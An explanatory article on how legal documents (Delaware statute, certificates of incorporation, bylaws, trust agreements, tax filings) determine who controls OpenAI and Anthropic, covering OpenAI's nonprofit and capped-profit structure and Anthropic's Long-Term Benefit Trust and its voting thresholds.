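# Who ultimately controls OpenAI and Anthropic: what charters, trust terms and attorney general filings show

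## Which documents show who controls an AI company, and how to read them

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are American companies that build artificial intelligence with investors' money. Each also has a body whose stated job is to hold the business to a public purpose. OpenAI's is a charity, the OpenAI nonprofit, founded in 2015 and now called the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who own no equity in the company. How much power either body has depends on legal documents, and a good test of those documents is who has the final decision under them if executives want to release a new model and someone objects.

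People inside a company settle most disagreements by arguing or threatening to leave. When that fails, the company's governing documents determine who can outvote, dismiss or sue whom. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's corporate statute sets the rules where their own documents don't.

### Stockholders, directors and officers

Stockholders own a corporation and elect its board of directors. Officers, such as the chief executive, run the company day to day. The company files its founding document, the certificate of incorporation, with the state. Lawyers often call this document a "charter", which is confusing in OpenAI's case because the OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a public statement of principles with no such legal role.

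Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the certificate provides otherwise. Section 142 leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws (the company's internal rules) or to the board. So the board is the first answer to the question about the model, since it can overrule the chief executive and can normally appoint a new one. But the statute doesn't require directors to vote on a product release. If they do nothing, the officers' decision stands, and anyone who objects has to find enough directors willing to take the matter up. By default, a majority of directors makes a quorum and a majority of those present decides, so on a board of seven, three votes are enough if only four directors attend.

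The next step is to find out who elects the board. In the simplest company, every share has one vote and the candidates with the most votes win, but few AI companies are that simple. Section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends* subchapter, lets a company issue several classes of stock with full, limited or no voting rights. It also lets a class's rights change on an outside event, such as a date, a sum of money raised or a decision by a named person. Under Section 141(d), a certificate of incorporation may give one class the right to elect its own directors. Someone who holds a few shares with almost no economic value may therefore choose most of the board. Anthropic's Class T stock is a class of this kind. Morley, Berger and Simmerman describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, drawing on their work as the company's outside lawyers.

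Section 141(d) also allows a certificate of incorporation to give some directors more votes than others, so the number of seats a group fills does not always show its share of the board's votes.

### What a public benefit corporation owes, and to whom

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company that Delaware regulates under the *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter of its code (sections 361 to 368). A PBC's certificate of incorporation must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 365(a) requires directors to balance that benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct.

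Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mainly gives directors room to turn down money. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that, in Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties to stockholders by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong owner for a public forum. A PBC's board could have weighed such concerns.

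The statute gives directors room to act but does little to let anyone enforce an obligation on them. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to a person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. A balancing decision also satisfies their duties to the company and its stockholders if they were informed and disinterested, and if the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A board could pass that test whether it released a risky model or withheld a profitable one. Under Section 365(c), unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director who fails to balance but has no conflict of interest has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of the rules on personal liability. Bad faith and disloyalty are among the few kinds of misconduct for which a certificate cannot excuse directors from paying damages, so most directors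 of a PBC risk little of their own money by failing to balance.

Section 366 requires a report on the public benefit at least every two years. The report goes only to stockholders unless the certificate or bylaws require publication. The board chooses the objectives, adopts the standards for measuring progress and assesses the company's success, and outside certification is optional.

Under the current statute, a company can drop its benefit purpose without a special vote. It follows the ordinary procedure for amending a certificate, set out in section 242 in the Delaware Code's *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* subchapter. The board adopts a resolution that proposes the change and declares it advisable, and then holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must approve it. A class of stock votes separately if the amendment would harm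 that class's own powers, preferences or special rights. Deleting a sentence about humanity's benefit does not obviously do that, so a class that can elect directors may have no veto over the deletion unless the certificate grants one. A company can make the purpose harder to remove by requiring a larger majority in its certificate, and under section 242(b)(4), repealing that requirement takes the same larger majority.

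Only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balancing duty. Section 367 requires them to hold at least 2% of the outstanding shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares if that is less. The $2 million threshold is the lower one for any company worth more than $100 million, so listing such a company lets many more investors sue. Users, neighbors, employees without stock and the general public still cannot sue, because directors owe them no duty under section 365(b) and they have no standing (the right to bring a case) under section 367.

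A charity, by contrast, has no stockholders, and its beneficiaries may be everyone, so the law relies chiefly on the state attorney general to enforce its purpose. Courts let a few others sue, such as the charity's directors, but a citizen who thinks a charity has strayed from its purpose can do little except ask the attorney general to act. Legal experts, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees who wanted to stop OpenAI's restructuring addressed Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025) to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Fortune (2025) reported that such petitioners wanted the two officials to use their authority to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose.

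Delaware's attorney general also has some power over ordinary companies. Section 124(3), in the Delaware Code's *Powers* subchapter, lets the attorney general sue to dissolve a corporation or to stop it from transacting unauthorized business. Releasing an AI model is clearly within an AI company's authorized business, so this would be a poor tool for enforcing the balance in section 365. When a company moves its work from a charity, whose purpose a public official can enforce, into a PBC, enforcement therefore depends mostly on investors.

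### The documents, in order of what they prove

The first document to read is the certificate of incorporation, which sets out any right a class of stock has to elect directors. Section 104, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, treats every later amendment as part of the certificate, so a reader needs either the original and all its amendments or the latest restated version. Under section 103(c)(8), Delaware's secretary of state permanently keeps a copy of each filed instrument as a public record, and anyone can order one for a fee. Courts accept a certified copy as initial proof that the company properly adopted and filed the document.

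Bylaws rank below the certificate, because any bylaw that conflicts with the certificate is void under section 109(b) of the Delaware Code. They often contain decisive details, such as the number of directors and how to fill an empty seat. Stockholders with votes can always amend them, and the certificate may give the board the same power. Companies do not file bylaws with Delaware. Under section 220, stockholders can see them, along with board minutes and certain contracts, by making a sworn written demand with a proper purpose. The company may attach confidentiality terms. Anyone without stock has to wait for a leak, a lawsuit or a stock market listing.

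Private voting and trust agreements may matter more than anything on file. Stockholders can bind themselves by contract to vote together, or hand their votes to a trustee under section 218. Under section 122(18), a company can also promise an investor that it will not take a particular step without that investor's approval. Such a contract cannot override the certificate, but it can restrict what the board can do. Section 218 requires a copy of a voting trust agreement to be kept at the company's office, where any stockholder may inspect it. The public has no such right and usually has only the company's summary. A summary proves that an agreement exists and shows how the company chooses to describe it, but it tends to leave out the exceptions and amendment clauses.

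Certificates, bylaws and private agreements create powers. A signed agreement with a state, such as the memorandum of understanding between the OpenAI nonprofit and California's attorney general, is a promise about how the signatory will use the powers it has. The agreement is good evidence of what the signatory owes the state, and the state can act on a breach. Outsiders usually cannot, and the two parties may be able to change the agreement between themselves. Attorneys general often publish these documents, and an outsider can file a public records request for any that are unpublished.

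An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public. It describes the other documents but creates none of the rights in them. It is still far better evidence than a press release, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought the shares sue over a material falsehood or omission, and good faith is almost no defense for the company. Anyone can read public filings free on the SEC's website, though companies may first submit a draft confidentially. The exhibits, which include the certificate and the bylaws, are often the most useful part. Where an exhibit differs from the summary in the main text, the exhibit governs the company. A company is also much more likely to be liable for a false statement of fact than for a stated ideal. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its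 2004 investor prospectus, but the words were not legally binding, as ABC News notes.

Company blog posts rank last. They are free to read and often give the clearest explanation of a structure's purpose, but the company can edit or withdraw them at any time, and doing so doesn't change any director's or trustee's voting rights. They are most useful for finding higher-ranked documents.

### Six questions for tracing a control chain

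A control chain is the sequence of bodies you find by asking who can appoint, remove or overrule each one, until no higher body remains. Six questions are enough to trace it. The rules below are Delaware's defaults, which a company's certificate of incorporation can often change.

1. **Who elects the directors?** Look in the certificate for classes with seats of their own, then count votes, which may differ widely from shares.
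2. **Who removes them?** Under section 141(k) a majority of the voting shares can remove a director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, removal requires cause. Where a class elected the director, only that class can remove the director without cause.
3. **Who fills vacancies?** Under section 223 the remaining directors do. For a seat that belongs to a class, the choice falls to the other directors whom that class elected.
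4. **Whose consent is needed?** Consent rights may sit in the certificate, in a contract with an investor or in an agreement with a state.
5. **Who can amend these rules?** Each document has its own procedure, and the easiest one to change sets the real level of protection.
6. **Who can sue?** A right without a plaintiff depends on goodwill.

An invented company, Larkmoor AI, shows how the answers fit together. Larkmoor is a private Delaware PBC with seven directors and the following stock.

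| Stock | Holder | Shares | Votes per share | Directors it elects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Employees and investors | 90 million | 1 | Three, together with Class B |
| Class B | Two founders | 10 million | 10 | Three, together with Class A |
| Class S | A trust with three trustees | 100 | Votes only on its own directors | Four |

Larkmoor states on its website that an independent trust controls the board. That is correct on the first question, since the trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders decide the other three seats because they cast 100 million of the 190 million general votes, or 52.6%, though they own a tenth of the shares.

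The trust's trustees can also dismiss any of their four directors without giving a reason, which the founders cannot do. The trustees don't have to wait for a meeting, because section 228 of the Delaware Code lets stockholders with enough votes act by written consent without prior notice. If the chief executive were about to release a model and the board would not intervene, the trustees could in principle replace four directors the same day. They could not order a halt themselves, but they could choose directors with the power to do so.

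The rule for filling vacancies can affect who controls a board. Under Larkmoor's certificate, when one of the trust's four directors resigns, the other three choose a successor. If the whole board made that choice, the six remaining directors could split three against three, and the trust would lose its majority for as long as the deadlock lasted.

The fourth question leads to Larkmoor's contract to buy computing power from one of its investors. In it, Larkmoor agreed not to suspend a commercial product for more than 30 days without that investor's approval. The board can still refuse to release a model, but if it withdraws a released model for more than 30 days without the investor's consent, Larkmoor faces a claim for breach.

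The answer to the fifth question undermines the website's claim. The certificate gives Class S the right to elect "four directors", but the total of seven appears only in the bylaws, which the founders have enough votes to amend on their own. With one written consent, they could enlarge the board to eleven, reserve the four new seats for the general stockholders and fill them all. The trust would still elect four directors, as the certificate requires, but the other seven could outvote them. The founders' directors could then propose deleting the public benefit from the certificate, and the founders could approve the change with their 52.6%. A certificate that fixed the board at seven, or gave Class S "a majority of the directors", would have prevented this, because amending the certificate first requires a board resolution, which the trust's four directors could block.

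The founders also have a second way around the trust, but unlike the first, it requires votes from other shareholders. The trust's private agreement lets holders of 75% of the general votes rewrite its terms without the trustees' consent. That is 142.5 million votes, so the founders would need another 42.5 million, a little under half of Class A. Control therefore runs from the officers to the board, from the board to the trust for as long as the board has seven seats, and from the trust to the founders.

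Larkmoor's trustees can sue over who sits on the board but not over how well the board weighs the public benefit. If Class A and Class B shares are worth $400 each, a suit over the balancing duty requires about two million shares, worth $800 million, or 5,000 shares after a listing. The trust could not bring such a suit in either case, because it holds only 100 shares, which have no market value. It could still contest the validity of an election, appointment or removal in Delaware's Court of Chancery under section 225, which allows any stockholder or director to do so.

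### Why every document needs a date

All six answers have to come from documents that were in force on the same day. The history of xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk started in 2023, shows how quickly an answer can go out of date. SilverFlume, Nevada's online business portal, lists a company's filings with their dates. Its *Filing History* (2023) for X.AI Corp., as it stood on 14 April 2023, has two entries, articles of incorporation and an initial list, both from 9 March. *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal* (Peterson) reported that the company had organized as a for-profit benefit corporation, joining OpenAI and Anthropic among AI developers with unusual structures.

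In May 2024 xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* cites CNBC, which found the change in records from the Nevada secretary of state's office. xAI made the change while Musk was in litigation with OpenAI, and apparently few people noticed. About a year later, on 5 May 2025, Fortune still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the benefit form. The 2023 articles were still a genuine public record, but a reader who relied on them alone would have wrongly concluded that xAI was still a benefit corporation.

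Statutes also change, which is a reason to check which version of a section a commentator used. The 2019 version of section 363 of the Delaware Code, *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, required approval from two-thirds of the voting stock before an ordinary corporation could become a PBC. The current section 363 has no such requirement and deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. In June 2026, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* changed section 242, effective 1 August. That change concerns votes on the number of authorized shares and does not amend the PBC sections.

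By April 2026, xAI's current articles would have shown only part of who controlled the company, because SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, had bought it. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported the purchase and Musk's acknowledgment in court that xAI was a for-profit business. Tracing control of xAI therefore also meant asking the same six questions about SpaceX.

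## OpenAI's nonprofit and the company beneath it, 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a charity with no owners. Its incorporator, Jonathan Levy, filed the certificate of incorporation of OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware on 8 December 2015. California requires most charities that operate there to register with its attorney general and attach their founding documents, so the certificate and the first bylaws are public in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017).

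Under the certificate, the corporation existed to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The technology would benefit the public, and OpenAI would seek to release it as open source "when applicable". The certificate also ruled out "the private gain of any person" and irrevocably dedicated the corporation's property to its charitable purposes. If OpenAI, Inc. closed, any assets left after it paid its debts would go to another charity or to a government. Two short articles near the end matter more for control. They gave the corporation no stock and no members, so there were no stockholders to elect the board.

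### How the board renewed itself

The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, gave the directors the powers that stockholders usually hold, including the power to choose their own successors. Each director was also a "member" of the corporation for as long as they served on the board. Only members could elect or remove directors, set the size of the board or amend the bylaws. They held elections every year and could remove a director at any time without giving a reason.

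These bylaws conflict with the certificate's ban on members, and the certificate outranks them. The conflict probably made no practical difference, because nobody outside the board had a vote either way. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 states that the organization had no members or stockholders, that no one else could appoint a director, and that no governance decision needed approval from outside the board.

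The members could remove a director by written consent, without a meeting or prior notice, if a majority of all members signed. On a board of eight, five directors could remove one of the other three before that person knew of it. The board could dismiss the chief executive either by unanimous written consent or at a meeting called with at least 48 hours' notice to every director. Under the usual quorum rule, if only five of the eight directors attended the meeting, three votes were enough.

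In 2017 OpenAI listed three directors: Chris Clark, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who later became chief executive. Musk left in February 2018 and later sued OpenAI. By March 2019 the board had eight directors, one more than the 2016 bylaws allowed, so the members had presumably amended them. OpenAI's purpose also changed. The open letter Not for Private Gain quotes an amended certificate, filed on 23 April 2020, that gives the purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

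No stockholder had to approve any of these changes. The main outside limit was charity law. The letter cites *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case which held that those who control a charity with a limited purpose have a special duty to advance that purpose and protect its assets. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce that duty.

### What the OpenAI Charter added

The OpenAI Charter of 2018 states that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests first. The Charter's most specific promise is that if another project that shared OpenAI's values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

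OpenAI's promise to step aside would have been hard to enforce. The Charter names no one to judge whether a rival qualifies or how close it is to building AGI, and it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI could also replace the text at any time. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, OpenAI's newer principles leave out the promise.

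The Charter did gain some legal weight in 2019, when OpenAI began to take investors' money and wrote the Charter's priority into their contracts.

### The capped-profit company

By 2018 the directors had concluded that donations could not pay for the computing power OpenAI needed. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) reports that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1, released in 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that employed most of its staff of about 100 people. In a limited partnership, a general partner manages the business, while limited partners contribute money or work and usually have little say in running it. OpenAI LP's limited partners were its investors and employees.

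OpenAI's announcement describes the nonprofit itself as the general partner, but its tax filings show an extra link. In one of them OpenAI lists a company called OpenAI GP LLC as the partnership's direct controlling entity. In its return for 2021 OpenAI explained that it controlled the partnership through control of the general partner, and that the partnership agreement put charitable purposes ahead of maximizing profits. The control chain therefore ran as follows:

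1. The nonprofit's directors chose one another and directed the nonprofit.
2. The nonprofit controlled OpenAI GP LLC.
3. OpenAI GP LLC managed OpenAI LP.
4. OpenAI LP employed the people who built the models.

By 2023 the group included several limited liability companies, and OpenAI GP LLC still held a managing role. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023) of Aestas, LLC, a holding company in the group, names OpenAI GP LLC as manager. Altman signed the agreement for the manager, as its chief executive, and for the members, under a power of attorney. So Altman, whom the nonprofit's board supervised, also acted for the company through which the board supervised the business. The rules for appointing and removing OpenAI GP LLC's officers would normally be in its operating agreement, which Delaware does not require it to file.

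OpenAI also said in the 2019 announcement that only a minority of directors could hold financial stakes in the partnership at one time, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission. Read literally, the voting rule would cover a decision to delay a lucrative model. But OpenAI set out the rule in a blog post, without explaining who would decide whether a conflict existed.

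The share of independent directors also varied. OpenAI reported four out of eight for 2020, and its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2022 lists six out of nine. The 2022 figure is consistent with Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023 that most of the board was independent. However, the tax form defines independence mainly by pay and business dealings, while Altman was describing directors without equity.

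### What investors were told, and how the cap worked

OpenAI put a warning in a large purple box at the start of its investor and employee paperwork. The Aestas agreement opens with a similar notice that the duty to the mission and the Charter takes precedence over "any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could spend all its cash flow on research without owing its members anything.

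Members of Aestas could not transfer their stakes or withdraw without the company's consent. The manager set the price and terms of organized share sales and chose who could take part. Anyone who left and did not sign a general release of legal claims within 60 days lost their entire stake. These terms gave the company leverage over members, whose stakes gave them no vote on the nonprofit's directors.

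OpenAI capped how much each investor could earn, at a multiple of their investment negotiated in advance. The cap for the first round was 100 times the investment, and OpenAI expected to set lower multiples later. For example, a first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that stake would otherwise have returned $1.5 billion, the remaining $500 million would have gone to the nonprofit.

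The nonprofit also held a capped stake of its own, so it could earn something even if no investor reached a cap. It received the stake in 2019 in exchange for assets it transferred to the partnership. OpenAI says an independent valuation showed that this was a fair price.

The cap affected who got the money but not who chose the board. It was set by contract and could change. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that it "may update our implementation as the world changes".

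### What Microsoft's money bought

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercializing any technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, told the magazine that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology" and would refuse a license that went against its mission. In early 2023 OpenAI announced another multibillion-dollar investment from Microsoft and said its nonprofit parent would still govern the company, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft's AI deal* (2025).

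Microsoft invested in the capped-profit company and gave the nonprofit no money directly. It had no seat on the nonprofit's board in these years, though it later held a nonvoting observer's seat for less than a year, until July 2024. According to Not for Private Gain, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it no right to AGI technologies, which Altman told the Senate were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Microsoft's rights therefore ended at AGI, but OpenAI's definition of AGI left plenty of room for argument about which technologies qualified. The two companies did not publish the contract at the time, so these accounts of its terms come from OpenAI and its critics.

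Microsoft still had considerable influence over OpenAI. It had invested $13 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft’s $13 Billion OpenAI Tie-Up Cleared by UK Watchdog* (2025), and it built the customized supercomputers on which OpenAI trained its models. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, and concluded in 2025 that it had held "material influence" since 2019 but had not moved to de facto control. Material influence is the lowest of three levels of control in British merger law, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *Open and shut*. The CMA's finding is consistent with OpenAI's documents. Microsoft could make a decision expensive for OpenAI, but it could not outvote or dismiss a director.

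### Who could stop a release

In this period, the nonprofit's sitting directors are the answer to five of the six questions for tracing a control chain. They elected and removed directors, filled vacancies, and could amend the certificate and the bylaws, all without an outsider's consent. The sixth question is who could sue, and the answer is mainly the attorneys general. Investors could sue over their contracts, but in those contracts they had accepted that the mission came first. On paper, the nonprofit's board had final authority over every safety decision, and no stockholder could replace it.

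The directors could have stopped a model's release by telling OpenAI GP LLC to hold it back and dismissing the chief executive if he refused. But they would have had to learn of the release in time, and the published documents set out no procedure for informing them or for halting a release. The 2016 bylaws contain rules on who may sit on an audit committee and when the board must review the president's pay, as well as an article on grants. The bylaws, the Charter and the 2019 announcement do not provide for a safety committee or a test that a model must pass, or require officers to tell the board before releasing one. OpenAI's tax return for 2020 describes reviewing every app that outside developers built with its models before the app went live, but that review covered customers' products rather than OpenAI's own model releases.

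OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run, judge a model safe to release or pull one from use. It also called for independent audits before new releases, though OpenAI's own governing documents required neither the standards nor the audits.

In November 2023 the board removed Altman as chief executive and director. He returned as chief executive within days, after virtually all of OpenAI's employees supported him. OpenAI then sought a new structure, including through a plan to end nonprofit control, though it said it did so because investors wanted conventional equity.

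## Anthropic's certificate and the first terms of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, 2021 to 2024

Seven people who had worked at OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. One of them, chief executive Dario Amodei, had written most of the OpenAI Charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* (2024). Anthropic's stockholders elect its directors, and the founders did not put a charity above the company. Their main departure from the usual arrangement was to create a trust that, as a stockholder, would in time elect most of the board.

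The idea for the Trust dates from 2021, when Anthropic's agreements with its Series A investors (the first buyers of its preferred stock) provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic had lawyers look for weaknesses in the design and chose the members. It also changed its stated purpose. The 2021 certificate of incorporation committed Anthropic to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with "the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

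When Anthropic closed its Series C round in May 2023, it amended its certificate to create Class T stock, which only the Long-Term Benefit Trust may hold. Anthropic published an account of the Trust that September, and its outside lawyers, Morley and colleagues, published another in October. Until June 2024, almost everything outsiders knew about the terms came from these two accounts.

### Why the founders added a trust

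Even in a PBC, directors answer only to stockholders, and they often receive part of their pay in stock. Anthropic argued in 2023 that these incentives suit most companies better than an AI developer. People who never deal with the company can't bargain with it over the harm its models do to them, as customers and suppliers can over price and terms. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME that PBC status gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". The founders wanted a stockholder with no financial interest so that someone other than investors would choose some of the directors.

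Anthropic did not expect the trustees to take part in ordinary commercial decisions. It wanted them to consider questions such as whether the company's leaders had reason to test future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

Anthropic's trustees, like Larkmoor's, cannot halt a release themselves. They have to persuade the directors or replace the ones they elect. As long as they elect only a minority of the board, even replacing all of those directors would not secure a majority vote.

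### The trustees and who can hold them to account

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, a form Delaware allows in which the trustees serve a stated aim and there are no beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, a trustee holds property for named people, who can sue if the trustee misuses it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's aim matches Anthropic's own, and Morley and colleagues describe it as combining the pursuit of profit with the company's mission and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. The trustees must therefore consider profit, even though they own no equity.

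The Trust Agreement gives Anthropic the right to take the trustees to court, and gives the same right to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers published the required stake or holding period in 2023. Those who can enforce the Trust are therefore among those it exists to counterbalance. The published descriptions mention no right for the public to sue.

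Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Kanika Bahl, who ran Evidence Action, a development nonprofit
- Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organization
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety
- Zach Robinson, interim head of Effective Ventures US

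Trustees serve for one year, and the trustees in office elect their successors, much as the early board of the OpenAI nonprofit did. But Anthropic's trustees must first consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments and consider their views. This gives the company's leaders a say in who oversees them, but no disclosed veto. Another trustee, a Delaware trust institution, handles administration and has no part in these choices.

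A separate agreement lets the trustees request any information or resources reasonably suited to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information or to avoid effort clearly out of proportion to the benefit. In its policy on the risks of new models, Anthropic also promised to give the board and the Trust the results of safety evaluations and a quarterly report on how well it was following the policy. OpenAI's early documents had no equivalent to these promises, which give the trustees information but not a vote.

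### The schedule, seat by seat

The Trust at first had the right to elect and remove one of five directors, then two, and then three. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years "in any event", and sooner if the company raised enough money.

Under the certificate, the Trust gains its third board seat on the "Final Phase-In Date", which is the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion in total. TIME, which reviewed a copy of the certificate, reported in May 2024 that Anthropic had passed its fundraising milestones and that the Trust would gain its second seat in July and its third in November.

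The board made its determination eight months before November, so in about March 2024, the month Amazon added $2.75 billion to its investment. Amazon and Google supplied most of the $7 billion that Anthropic had raised over the previous year. Their money brought forward the Trust's right to a majority by two and a half years.

The table matches seats to people. Because the certificate names no directors, the matches rely partly on the discussion that followed *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* on the website LessWrong, and are less certain than the dates.

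| Seat | Director in the first half of 2024 | Who elects the director |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty, then Jay Kreps from May | The Trust, from 2023 |
| 2 | Luke Muehlhauser, until May | The Trust, from July 2024 |
| 3 | Daniela Amodei | Common stockholders, then the Trust from November 2024 |
| 4 | Yasmin Razavi | Holders of voting preferred stock |
| 5 | Dario Amodei | Common stockholders |

The news site Vox had reported that the Trust would elect its first director, the fifth on the board, in the fall of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the choice until 29 May 2024. The Trust chose Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. Muehlhauser left the board at the same time, so it still had four members.

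By then two trustees had left. Matheny stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, and Christiano in April 2024 to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. The three remaining trustees had not yet chosen replacements. The Trust also had not filled all the board seats it was entitled to fill, and Anthropic announced a board majority of Trust-appointed directors only in April 2026.

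### The failsafe

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make a major change to the Trust or its rights. The trustees and the stockholders can make one by agreement. The trustees and the directors can do the same, but only until the Trust can elect a majority of the board, presumably because the trustees could otherwise rewrite their own terms with the help of directors they had chosen. A supermajority of stockholders can also make a change without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues write that the same processes apply to the Trust Agreement, the certificate and the main agreements between the company and the Trust.

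Anthropic called the stockholders' power a "failsafe", reasoning that the Trust was an experiment and that few people get such a design right on the first try. The required supermajority would rise as the Trust gained seats, because the company would have more experience with the arrangement and the stakes would be higher.

The argument for such a clause is fairly strong. The trustees elect one another, and no published term lets anyone else dismiss them. If they became incompetent or pursued their own aims, they could keep choosing like-minded successors indefinitely. A court could act against trustees who broke the Trust's terms, but it could do little about trustees who followed the terms and judged badly. A passage from the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduced under the heading *AI Lab Watch*, reports this defense and a second, that many of Anthropic's stockholders care about AI safety and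 would be hard to unite against the Trust without good cause.

The supermajority clause can protect stockholders from trustees who are doing their job as well as from bad ones. Its main effect depends on how large the supermajority is and who holds the votes, and Anthropic had not published either.

### The case that the Trust might be powerless

In *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (27 May 2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a site that tracked the conduct of AI companies, argued that a few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to reach the unpublished threshold for stripping the trustees of their powers. Trustees who knew this might avoid doing anything those investors disliked, even if the investors never used that power.

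He also worried about the clause that lets the company and long-term stockholders enforce the Trust, which he did not understand and thought might be another way to overrule the trustees. Anthropic had not published the percentage behind the word "supermajority", and he reasoned that doing so would do the company little harm unless the figure made the Trust look weak. He objected that Anthropic took credit for the Trust's independence while withholding the terms needed to judge it, though he did not argue that the Trust should have as much power as possible.

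Readers disputed the inference. One suggested that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic feared alarming investors and staff six months after OpenAI's board had dismissed Altman. But the same reader expected major investors to know the terms already, which weakens the explanation because disclosure could then alarm only smaller investors and staff.

Another reader objected to the word "powerless", which they took to mean that investors could trivially override the Trust, for instance by a simple majority. They put the chance of that below 5%. Others replied that OpenAI's directors had full legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. The two sides were partly talking about different things. Legal documents can settle whether someone may overrule the trustees, but they show little about what would happen if employees and investors refused to accept the trustees'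 decision.

Within days, TIME published Anthropic's answer about Amazon and Google. Israel said neither company owned voting shares, so neither could elect directors or count toward a supermajority. Holders of Series B stock, much of which the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had bought before it collapsed, could not do either. A person familiar with the matter told TIME that Amazon and Google each owned less than 15% of Anthropic.

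If Israel was right, the most alarming version of the objection is wrong. He was only answering an interview question, but his answer is consistent with Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which describes the holders of its nonvoting Class N stock as primarily strategic business partners.

### What the certificate showed

In June 2024 Stein-Perlman ordered the certificate and its earlier versions from the State of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) includes the clause that sets the missing numbers. To change the Trust's rights in the certificate, stockholders must reach the "Transfer Approval Threshold", either through separate approval from three groups or through a set percentage of all general votes. Neither route counts nonvoting preferred stock, and the second also excludes any votes attached to Class T.

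| Votes required | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **By group:** founders' voting common stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| Series A preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 50% |
| Other voting preferred stock | More than 50% | At least 75% |
| **Or overall:** all general votes | At least 75% | At least 85% |

These thresholds don't match Anthropic's earlier description well. Before November 2025, the first route required only a simple majority in each of three groups, not a supermajority. The requirement for Series A never rose. Anthropic had written that the thresholds would increase as the Trust's power phased in, but those that did rise went up only once, a year after the Trust was due to gain its third seat. The lower thresholds therefore still applied during the first year in which the Trust could elect a majority. Stein-Perlman called the company's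 wording "odd and misleading" if it referred to this clause, but said it might refer to the Trust Agreement.

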